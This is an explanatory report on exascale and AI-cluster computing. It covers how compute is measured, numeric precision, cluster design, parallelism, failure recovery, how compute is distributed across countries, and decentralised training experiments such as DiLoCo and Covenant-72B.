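# Exascale computing and the concentration of AI training infrastructure in a few countries

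## Exascale machines, AI clusters and how they are measured

Exascale computers perform at least 10^18 arithmetic operations a second. Governments built the first ones mainly for scientific work such as climate modelling, materials research, fusion and the maintenance of nuclear weapons. Around the same time, companies began building large clusters of specialised chips to train AI models. By the usual measures of AI computing, the biggest clusters are now far past the exascale mark. Few countries host them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 such systems, perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and reports that about 75% of their combined performance was in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025. A developer elsewhere who wants to train a large model may well have to rent computing from a foreign company, subject to foreign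 law.

### Operations, speed and precision

The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Floating-point numbers are a computer's version of scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent that places the point. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" on such numbers, but in practice engineers count additions and multiplications. FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s a speed, though many data sheets confusingly use "FLOPS" for the speed. A machine that runs at one exaFLOP/s (10^18 a second) for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. "Compute" can mean either a machine's capacity or the total work done. The US Department of Energy puts a person with pen and paper at one operation a second and a personal computer's processor at about 150 billion.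 The person would need about 32 billion years to do what an exascale machine does in one second.

A machine's speed means little without its precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. The standard 64-bit format uses 52 bits for digits and 11 for the exponent, which keeps the relative rounding error near 10^-16, according to a table in *A differentiable software suite for accelerated simulation of turbulent flows* (2026). The standard 16-bit format has 10 bits for digits and an error near 10^-3. BF16, a 16-bit format that Google introduced, moves three of those bits to the exponent. This raises the error to near 10^-2 but lets the format represent numbers up to around 10^38, compared with tens of thousands for the standard 16-bit format.

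Physics simulation is the main reason to want 64 bits. A simulation of airflow, for example, divides space into a grid with spacing h and time into steps of length τ, and recalculates every grid point at each step. The error from approximating continuous space with a grid shrinks as h shrinks. But every operation also rounds its result, and these rounding errors accumulate with the number of steps, roughly as ε/τ, where ε is the rounding error of the format. A finer grid needs shorter steps to stay stable (in a diffusion problem, halving the spacing requires four times as many steps), so refining the grid increases the rounding error. *What Bloats Your Floats?* (Mazumder, Budanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect in a standard test equation from fluid dynamics. Going from 64 to 32 bits made almost no difference to the total error with 100 grid points per unit of length, but multiplied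 it by 1.7 with 500 points and by about 100,000 with 10,000 points.

They conclude that scientists use 64 bits more often than they need to, because most real simulations run on grids so coarse that the grid error is much larger than the rounding error. By lowering precision selectively in weather and climate code, they made it run up to 1.8 times as fast. By contrast, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, dispute the idea that AI chips can imitate 64-bit arithmetic by combining many low-precision multiplications. They estimate that this suits less than 10% of scientific computing, since it helps only where multiplication of large, dense matrices dominates the work. All of them work for AMD, which competes with Nvidia on this point, although AMD's own MI455X chip is also weak at 64 bits. The two papers are compatible,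 because some scientific codes can use lower precision while others still need hardware that computes in 64 bits.

Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* that AI training consists largely of matrix multiplications that tolerate low precision without much loss of accuracy. This is partly because training adjusts a model's parameters many times using small samples of data. Each adjustment is already a noisy estimate, and modest rounding adds a little more noise. Developers still use 16 or 32 bits for the steps that need them. Between 2019 and 2025, the field moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training and partly on to 8-bit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, gives as its best guess in *Methodology* that most frontier training runs now use 8 bits.

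Chip designers have favored the lower-precision arithmetic used in AI, the more lucrative market, over 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, reaches at most 67 teraFLOP/s (67 × 10^12 floating-point operations per second) at 64 bits. Its successor, the B200, reaches 40, and the later B300 reaches 1.3. Speed at 16 bits more than doubled from the H100 to the B200.

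The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the TOP500, ranks machines by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic. Its test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), times how long a machine takes to solve a large system of linear equations. A variant, HPL-MxP, lets the machine do much of the work at lower precision. The same hardware can therefore have several correct speed figures. For LineShine, the Chinese machine ranked first, TOP500 (2026) lists 2.2 exaFLOP/s on HPL, 7.9 on HPL-MxP and a theoretical 64-bit peak of 2.7.

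### The parts of an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a large number of AI chips on one site, connected by a network fast enough for them to train one model together. Pilz and colleagues use the term "AI supercomputer" and require a single contiguous campus. They count a chip as an AI chip if it supports low-precision formats, has circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, and has very fast memory. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally made for video games, but Google's TPUs and several others also qualify.

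A chip's speed in practice depends heavily on its memory. According to NVIDIA, an H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and reads it at 3.35 terabytes a second. In the time it takes to fetch one byte, the chip could perform about 300 16-bit operations. It runs near full speed only if it uses each number many times after fetching it, which matrix multiplication allows but much scientific code does not.

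No single chip can hold a large model. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up two terabytes, the memory of 25 H100s, and training adds working data on top of that. The chips have to exchange results constantly. H100s in the same server exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second. Traffic between servers runs over a separate, slower network, usually of optical and copper cable, and the design of that network strongly affects how many chips can usefully work on one job.

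Computing equipment turns electricity into heat, and modern AI data centres need so much cooling that the cooling equipment usually sits around the buildings or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of power supplied to the computing equipment. About $26 billion of that pays for servers and networking, and the rest pays for land, buildings, and power and cooling equipment.

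"Cluster", "data centre" and "region" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A data-centre campus is a single site with one or more buildings, which may hold one cluster, several, or only ordinary servers with no AI chips. Campuses open in stages, so any figure for their capacity needs a date. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area from which a cloud company rents out computing. Customers cannot tell from a region's name how many AI chips it has or whether they share a network good enough for training.

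Sites with the same owner do not automatically form one cluster. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into signal delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee to its others.

Training and inference make different demands on such machines. Training fits a model's parameters to data. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes it as intensive, long-running computation with a fairly predictable power draw, typically in dedicated facilities. Inference runs the finished model for users. An operator can split it into separate requests and send each to whichever machine is free, often at even lower precision. Epoch AI thinks inference is more likely to use 4-bit integers than 8-bit numbers. Owners can switch the same chips between training and inference, so a count of a country's AI chips is an upper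 limit on how many it could use for training. The usable number may be well below that limit if the chips sit in many small groups.

### From one chip to an exaFLOP/s

Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic "with sparsity", which assumes the chip can skip half the multiplications because the model has zeros in the right places. Most work does not meet this condition. The dense speed, without skipping, is half that, 989 teraFLOP/s, or nearly 10^15 operations a second. One exaFLOP/s is 10^18 operations a second, so it takes about 1,000 H100s to reach it.

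At 64-bit precision, the same chip peaks at 67 teraFLOP/s, so an exaFLOP/s takes about 15,000 chips. In practice it takes more, because the TOP500 ranks machines by their measured speed on the HPL benchmark, which is always below their peak.

Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, was the largest known AI cluster in March 2025, though it has since fallen well behind its successor. Pilz and colleagues credit it with 200,000 chips, a mix of H100s and the closely related H200s, and 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s (200 exaFLOP/s) at 16 bits. Their dataset includes new systems only if they have at least 1% of the leader's performance, so a new cluster of 1,000 H100s, with about 1 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits, would not have qualified that month. An exascale machine is therefore small by AI standards, although exascale is a landmark in scientific computing.

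Power draw gives a rough check on such figures. At 700 watts each, 200,000 chips draw 140 megawatts. Epoch AI's model multiplies this by about 1.74 to include the rest of the servers, the network and storage, using a ratio from an Nvidia rack. It then multiplies by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other overheads, which gives 290 to 340 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues put Colossus at about 300 megawatts. By the same arithmetic, the servers and network of a 1,000-chip cluster need only 1.2 megawatts, compared with 16 to 42 megawatts for the five machines that reach an exaFLOP/s on HPL.

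Theoretical peaks also overstate the useful performance of AI clusters. When Pilz and colleagues calculate how large a machine a training run needed, they assume the machine achieved 40% of its peak. On that assumption, Colossus would deliver about 80 exaFLOP/s of useful work.

Because owners mix chips of several makes and ages, analysts often convert everything into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI divides a site's peak 8-bit speed by 1.979 × 10^15, the dense 8-bit speed of one H100. A B200, at about 4.5 × 10^15, counts as 2.3 H100s. This measure leaves out memory and network performance, and the choice of precision can shift a comparison between countries. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, American systems have 4.8 times the performance of Chinese ones at 16 bits, but 7.7 times as many H100-equivalents, probably because more of the Chinese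 machines use chips that gain little or no speed from running at 8 bits.

### Where a machine stands, who owns it and who uses it

A cluster can be credited to the country where it is located, the home country of the company that owns it, or the home country of the company that uses it. Epoch AI's inventory of data centres records location, owner and user in separate columns. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, it lists the United States as the location, Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as the only user. The term "owner" can be ambiguous, because the company that owns the chips may not own or operate the building that houses them.

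Much of the separation between who owns a cluster and who uses it comes from the cloud business. Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, use some of their chips themselves and rent out others. The think tank interface distinguishes two ways to make a large GPU cluster profitable: the operator signs up one anchor customer, often a frontier AI lab, or rents capacity on demand to many clients with different needs. Under the first arrangement, one company can use a whole site without owning any of it. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to give the AI developer Anthropic the entire capacity of Colossus 1, over 220,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The site's user changed within a month, while its location and owner stayed the same. Its successor has four users, including Anthropic and the owner,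 according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

These examples all lie inside one country, so the distinction doesn't affect national totals, but it does across borders. Suppose an American company owns a cluster near Frankfurt and rents it to a French lab. The machine would count as German on a map of data centres, American in a table of corporate assets, and French in a survey of who trains models. Germany can tax the building and regulate its power supply, but the United States has authority over the owner. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes the general point that a country can have less control than the location of data suggests, because control also depends on who owns the hardware and on the supply chain behind it.

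The evidence is strongest on where sites are and weakest on who uses them. Epoch AI's inventory lists a country for all 96 of its sites, a chip owner for 86 and a user for 71, though it labels some of these owners and users as only likely or speculative. Buildings show up in satellite photographs and planning permits, but rental contracts between AI labs and cloud companies are often secret.

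## Why training a frontier model takes so much computing in one place

The amount of arithmetic in a training run depends mainly on how many parameters the model has and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it learns from. The usual rule is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, where a language model predicts the next token, each parameter multiplies one number and the model adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass. One gives the gradients of a layer's parameters, meaning how much the prediction error would change if each parameter changed slightly. The other gives the gradients of the layer's inputs, which the calculation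 for the previous layer needs. Each takes two operations per parameter, which brings the total to six. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The rule is approximate. It leaves out attention, which compares each token with earlier ones and takes more computing as the text gets longer. Many recent models are also "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those active parameters. The rule also assumes that data passes through each layer once. *Astra* (Reece, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra runs data through the same block several times. If that is right, using the number of stored parameters underestimates Astra's computation.

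### How long a run takes

Dividing the work by the useful speed of the machine gives the running time:

running time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. They lose much of the rest while waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The examples here assume 40%, though real runs vary.

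GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any model. Epoch AI estimates it at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data. A cluster of 200,000 H100s, about the size of Colossus in March 2025, has a peak 16-bit speed of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s and a useful speed of 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so it would need 136 days to do that much computing. A machine with a peak 16-bit speed of one exaFLOP/s would need about 74 years at the same 40% utilization.

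| Machine | 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP (Astra) | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100s | 136 days | 15 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 7.4 years | 290 days |
| 1 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits (about 1,000 H100s) | 74 years | 7.9 years |

An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits, so training at that precision could halve these times if utilisation stayed the same.

OpenAI's cluster was in the same range. Its president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), and Nvidia's chief executive said they were Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip has the computing power of about 2.3 H100s, the run would take around four months on 100,000 of them. *GPT 6*, a commentator's web page with approximate dates, lists pretraining as running from about January to July 2026. That fits reasonably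 well, though utilisation may have been somewhat below 40%. The match only weakly confirms Epoch AI's estimate, which may be based on the same public statements.

A developer with fewer chips can compensate by training for longer, but only up to a point. A long run mostly uses the algorithms and chips available when it started, so a rival who starts later can overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35-fold, or about 4.05-fold combined. If a run has to finish by a fixed date, starting T years before that date gives it T years of computing, but with methods and chips that are worse by a factor of 4.05^T. The ratio T ÷ 4.05^T is highest at T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate for the longest sensible run (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). To do Astra's estimated compute in 8.6 months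 at 40% utilisation, a developer needs at least 105,000 H100s, compared with about 11,000 for 10^26 FLOP.

### Splitting one model across many chips

The chips need to be near each other because training is a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the one before. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training software calculates the gradients and adjusts all the parameters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Meta in which a step takes about 20 seconds. At that rate, a 136-day run has almost 600,000 steps, and in ordinary synchronous training the chips must pool their results at the end of each one.

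The GPUs also have to share the model, which takes up far more memory during training than afterwards. With Adam, the most common method of adjusting parameters, training needs about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the parameter, and eight for two running averages based on past gradients. A model with two trillion parameters, a size that Salpekar and colleagues mention for a job on 32,000 GPUs, therefore needs about 32 terabytes, the memory of 400 H100s. Intermediate results take up additional memory. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token, which reduces arithmetic but not memory, because the cluster still has to hold them all.

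Engineers divide the work in several ways, which differ greatly in how much traffic they cause.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and a different part of the batch. Each group runs the forward and backward passes on its own text to compute gradients. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. Each group has to share one number per parameter per step, however much text it has processed. Larger batches therefore reduce communication per token, but beyond some size they add little to what the model learns per step.

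Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer across several chips. Each chip multiplies the input by its part of the matrix, and the chips have to combine their partial results before the next calculation can start. In the usual design they do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In a model with 100 layers that represents each token as 16,384 numbers, one set of results for a text of 8,192 tokens comes to about 270 megabytes at 16 bits, and the chips have to combine such a set 400 times. They can do little else in the meantime, so engineers normally keep tensor parallelism inside a server or rack, where the links are fastest.

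Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. The first group of chips might hold the first ten layers, run the text through them and send the output to the group with the next ten. After the last group finishes, gradients travel back along the same route. Only neighbouring groups communicate, and in the same example they exchange 270 megabytes once in each direction. The drawback is that later groups sit idle until the first output reaches them. To keep more groups busy at once, developers split the batch into small pieces that follow each other through the pipeline. With p groups and m pieces, each group is idle for (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1) of the time. For eight groups, that is 47% with eight pieces and 10% with 64.

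Large training runs combine several kinds of parallelism. At Meta, each replica is a group of thousands of GPUs that share one copy of the model through tensor and pipeline parallelism. These GPUs also use expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different chips, and context parallelism, which splits up long texts. Data parallelism connects the replicas.

### What the network has to carry

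Replicas of a model must exchange large amounts of data to average their gradients. Suppose a model of two trillion parameters trains on 100,000 GPUs in 16 replicas (Meta settled on 10 to 20). At 16 bits, the gradients of one replica take up 4 terabytes, or 640 megabytes for each of its 6,250 GPUs. The GPUs that hold the same part of the model in different replicas form a ring of 16. Each GPU divides its gradients into 16 portions of 40 megabytes and sends one to the next GPU in the ring, which adds its own gradients and passes on the sum. After 15 rounds, each GPU has the complete total for one portion, and 15 more rounds distribute the totals to all 16 GPUs.

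Each GPU thus sends 30 portions, or 1.2 gigabytes, per step. That is a light load for one chip in a modern cluster, but the 6,250 GPUs of a replica together send 7.5 terabytes. If the replicas were in different cities, each linked to the next at 100 gigabits a second, the exchange would take 10 minutes, and the run needs one every 20 seconds. Keeping up would require links of at least 3 terabits a second. This constraint isn't absolute, because a company can pay to build such links, and some researchers are trying to make replicas communicate far less often.

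Distance delays signals, and adding cable does not shorten the delay. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. Over that distance, the 30 rounds of the ring would add 0.15 seconds to a 20-second step, which hardly matters. Tensor parallelism would be far too slow, since its 400 exchanges would add at least two seconds for every 8,192 tokens.

Salpekar and colleagues, describing Meta's network, write that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably takes up several buildings. The delay between GPUs in different racks of the same zone of a building is 7 times as long as between GPUs in the same rack. It is 15 times as long across zones and 30 times as long across buildings. The links between zones and between buildings also can't carry all the data the GPUs could send at once. Meta therefore also keeps each replica inside one zone or building and lets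 only the gradient exchange cross between buildings. So "one place" can mean a group of nearby buildings on a single network.

Standard communication software also works poorly at this size. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a replacement Meta developed because traditional methods ran into limits on throughput and delay.

### Failures and checkpoints

In ordinary synchronous training, the whole run stops when one chip fails. On a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day for the whole job. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives a similar estimate of one breakdown about every three hours for clusters with tens of thousands of GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions at Meta, and the chips' high-bandwidth memory was the most common cause.

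Some chips produce wrong numbers without crashing, which makes their faults harder to catch. These errors caused 37 of Meta's interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than 10 million.

The training software regularly saves a checkpoint so that an interrupted run can resume from there. *MoFa* (2025) lists its contents as the parameters, the state of the optimiser (such as Adam's running averages) and the seeds of the random number generators. For the two-trillion-parameter model, this comes to more than 20 terabytes. According to *FFTrainer*, checkpoints are too large and storage networks too slow for developers to save one after every step.

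After a failure, the operator's software has to find the faulty server, replace it, reconnect all the GPUs, load the checkpoint and run an unusually slow first step. At Meta, reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. *FFTrainer* cites a case in which it took 1,000 seconds with only 2,048 GPUs, so a company that buys the same chips as Meta can't count on reconnecting them as quickly.

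Meta's 32,000-GPU job spent 95 to 97% of its time on effective training. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes each time. A 10-minute restart would leave 8 minutes out of 18, or 44%, for training, and part of that would go to repeating the steps since the last checkpoint. The larger cluster also seems to be less reliable per server, since at the smaller job's failure rate per server, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 50 minutes.

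When a GPU fails, Meta's method restarts only the replica that contains it while the others carry on. Once the restarted replica is ready, it copies the current parameters from a healthy one and contributes gradients of zero for one step, after which all replicas are identical again. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80%. The run trains on less data while a replica is missing, but this had no significant effect on the final model in tests with 256 GPUs, from which Meta extrapolates to the full cluster. It is hard to say how the method ranks against the many others, because according to *FailBench* (2026) no published study had compared recovery methods across different training set-ups on the same cluster.

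Utilisation estimates often exclude stoppages. If the 40% figure in the earlier examples excludes them, Astra's compute would take 170 days on 200,000 H100s with 80% effective time, and over 300 days with 44%.

### Reinforcement learning

All of this describes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers follow it with reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as solving science problems, writing code and acting as an assistant. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

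Generating attempts is a form of inference and needs much less communication than pretraining. Each group of chips holds one copy of the parameters but no gradients or running averages. For two trillion parameters at 16 bits, that takes about 50 H100s instead of 400, plus some working memory. The groups don't need each other's results. Each sends its attempts to the training cluster as text, and an attempt of 50,000 tokens fits into 200 kilobytes. Each group also occasionally receives updated parameters, which total 4 terabytes in this example and take a little over five minutes to arrive over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. The chips can keep working with slightly outdated parameters while they wait.

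Failures do less damage as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that machines that generate and score attempts have no progress to lose, so a failed machine can load the parameters and restart in under a minute. The cluster that updates the model still needs checkpoints.

The training method determines how much of the work a developer can move elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, generation makes up a quarter of the operations. Its share of chip time is probably larger, because the model generates each attempt one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. The share also rises if the developer discards many attempts. A developer with several small, scattered clusters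 could therefore do a good part of reinforcement learning on them, but would still need the large cluster for pretraining and for updating a model this size.

### Growth, and how much anyone knows

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, shows that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The Epoch AI website gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for this factor. Training compute for the broader group of models that Epoch AI counts as notable has grown by a factor of about 4.3 a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data.

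More chips, faster chips and longer runs all contributed. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in leading clusters and the 16-bit speed per chip each grew 1.6 times a year between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training runs became about 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplied together, these give growth of 3.6 times a year, well short of 5. The move to 8-bit training may explain part of the gap, and the figures also come from different sets of models and machines. Epoch AI expects runs to reach the nine-month limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. To keep up the pace after that, developers will have to use more chips for each run or spread runs across several clusters.

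The record has recently risen more slowly than this trend. Before Astra, the largest known training run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, 14 months before Astra. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied the record by more than six in that time, but Astra's estimate is less than twice Grok 4's. Growth may have slowed, or the largest runs may be missing from the data. About half of Epoch AI's 1,102 notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Runs above 10^26 FLOP are still becoming more common. Epoch AI dates the first, xAI's Grok-3, to February 2025 and extrapolates to about 30 by the start of 2027.

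Developers usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If a developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens, anyone can apply the formula. If not, an estimator may be able to work from the number of chips and the length of the run. For some models even those are unknown, and Epoch AI has instead compared their benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This method is the least reliable, because better algorithms let a newer model reach the same score with less computing.

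Such estimates can be off by several times. Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for its Opus 4 models. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov lowered his guess for the number of active parameters from 650 to 450 billion, and for the training data from 120 to 60 tokens per parameter. By the formula, these changes reduce the total from 3.0 × 10^26 to 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the original figure. Anthropic has published neither number, and other combinations would also fit its statement.

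Compute estimates also usually cover only the final training run. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but probably more to develop it, including experiments. A frontier developer therefore needs considerably more computing than the formula gives for its finished model, although many experiments can run on smaller clusters.

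## Experiments in training with less computing or across scattered sites

If the replicas of a model must average their gradients every 20 seconds, training needs either one site or extremely fast links between sites. Several research groups have loosened that requirement by making replicas communicate far less often. Others have reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, so a smaller site is enough. Both approaches could help countries without a giant cluster, but they also help the companies that already have one.

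### Synchronising less often

The best-known method comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo* (short for "distributed low-communication"), let each replica train alone for hundreds of steps before it contacts the others. All M sites start a round with the same parameters, θ_old. Each trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, with an ordinary optimiser, and ends up with slightly different parameters θ_m. The sites then average the distance each has moved:

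Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

A second, "outer" optimiser treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update θ_old, and every site starts the next round from the result. This optimiser uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Simply averaging the parameters, without momentum, gave clearly worse models.

Because the sites communicate once every H steps, total traffic falls by a factor of H. In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters with H = 500. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same computing and data. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9%. The models were tiny, though, with at most 400 million parameters.

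Copies of a model can drift apart while they train alone. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) found in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that this problem gets worse with more sites but eases with bigger models. With eight replicas synchronizing every 30 steps (H = 30), the final loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a 35-million-parameter model, but only 1.1% higher for a 2.4-billion-parameter model. With two replicas, the larger model did slightly better than ordinary training.

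Loss falls slowly as developers add computing, so even a 1% penalty takes substantial extra computing to offset. Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), estimates that going from one replica to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 replicas would need six times as much computing as a single site to get the same result.

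DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not the peak, since every site has to send a whole model's worth of changes at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) solves this by dividing the parameters into fragments and synchronising them at different times while training continues. The method also sends each number with only 4 bits. In the earlier two-trillion-parameter example, each replica needed a link of 3 terabits a second. Sending 4-bit updates once every 100 steps would reduce that to 7.5 gigabits a second, which a company can get without laying its own cable, though the published tests only cover far smaller models.

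Even then, the fastest site has to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a central program that removes this wait by collecting updates from whichever sites are ready, giving more weight to those that have processed more text, and sending back the result. If a site fails, the others carry on. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, eight decoupled groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for one synchronised run that could continue on fewer chips after a failure. The team also trained models on roughly a thousand real chips, with simulated failures. Models with up to 9 billion parameters scored about as well as those from ordinary training.

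*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* goes further by letting replicas agree only approximately, which makes slow or broken connections less disruptive. It tests models with up to around a billion parameters.

### Runs over the public internet

Several start-ups have used such methods to pool chips that belong to other people. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind as of March 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which ran mostly on consumer graphics cards. The compute figures below assume six operations per parameter per token, and the last column compares them with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

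| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants | Reported efficiency | Astra's compute relative to the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 at a time | 82% of time spent computing | 16,000 times |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | at least 70, up to 20 at a time | 94.5% of time spent computing | 2,000 times |
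| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 | 63% of an H100 cluster's output per unit of compute | 36,000 times |

The efficiency figures are not comparable, because those for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B cover only the time chips spent waiting for the network and leave out any extra training needed to make up for infrequent synchronisation.

The Covenant run trained a 72-billion-parameter model. Each participant trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds over connections of 500 megabits a second down and 110 up, which is little bandwidth for a model of that size. To make this possible, participants sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, at 2 bits each. They kept the remainder and added most of it to the next round's changes, so that small but persistent changes were eventually sent. Anyone could join, and a checking program tested whether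 each contribution improved the model before counting it.

Covenant-72B is roughly as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on almost twice as much text. It scored higher on two of seven tests and lower on the other five, mostly by a few points. Earlier attempts did much worse. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research trained over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens, scored 24% on a four-option multiple-choice test, about what random guessing would give.

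Each Covenant participant needed at least eight B200s, which are data-centre chips, so hobbyists with home computers could not take part over the internet. Twenty such participants have the computing power of about 370 H100s. They exchanged their updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American company, so the run depended partly on American infrastructure.

Pluralis-8B came closer to the popular image of people training a model together on consumer cards at home. One such card can't hold and train a full model of that size, so Avraham and colleagues used pipeline parallelism, splitting the model into seven stages and giving each participant one. They compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold so that home connections could carry it. Over 40 days the system handled 669 arrivals and 607 departures. No participant ever had the whole model, but control was much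 more centralized than the hardware, because Pluralis itself ran the services that admitted participants, saved checkpoints and monitored the run.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining. Prime Intellect used over 800 nodes to generate attempts at tasks for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, and this took four times as much computing as the training itself. Prime Intellect then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a conventional centralised setting.

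According to Epoch AI, the compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and their technical reports are 15 months apart, which implies growth of about fivefold a year. At that rate, which is based on only two runs, decentralised training is not gaining on the frontier.

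Gathering enough chips is probably a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks a frontier-scale run over the internet is technically feasible but doubts that anyone will assemble the chips for it this decade. Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, 100 days of training would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of Astra's estimate. The Bitcoin network has perhaps $30 billion of equipment, enough to pay for a gigawatt-scale AI site, but the owners earn money directly from that equipment. A company with $30 billion for AI training could build an efficient data centre, so it has little reason to spread its chips over thousands of strangers' connections.

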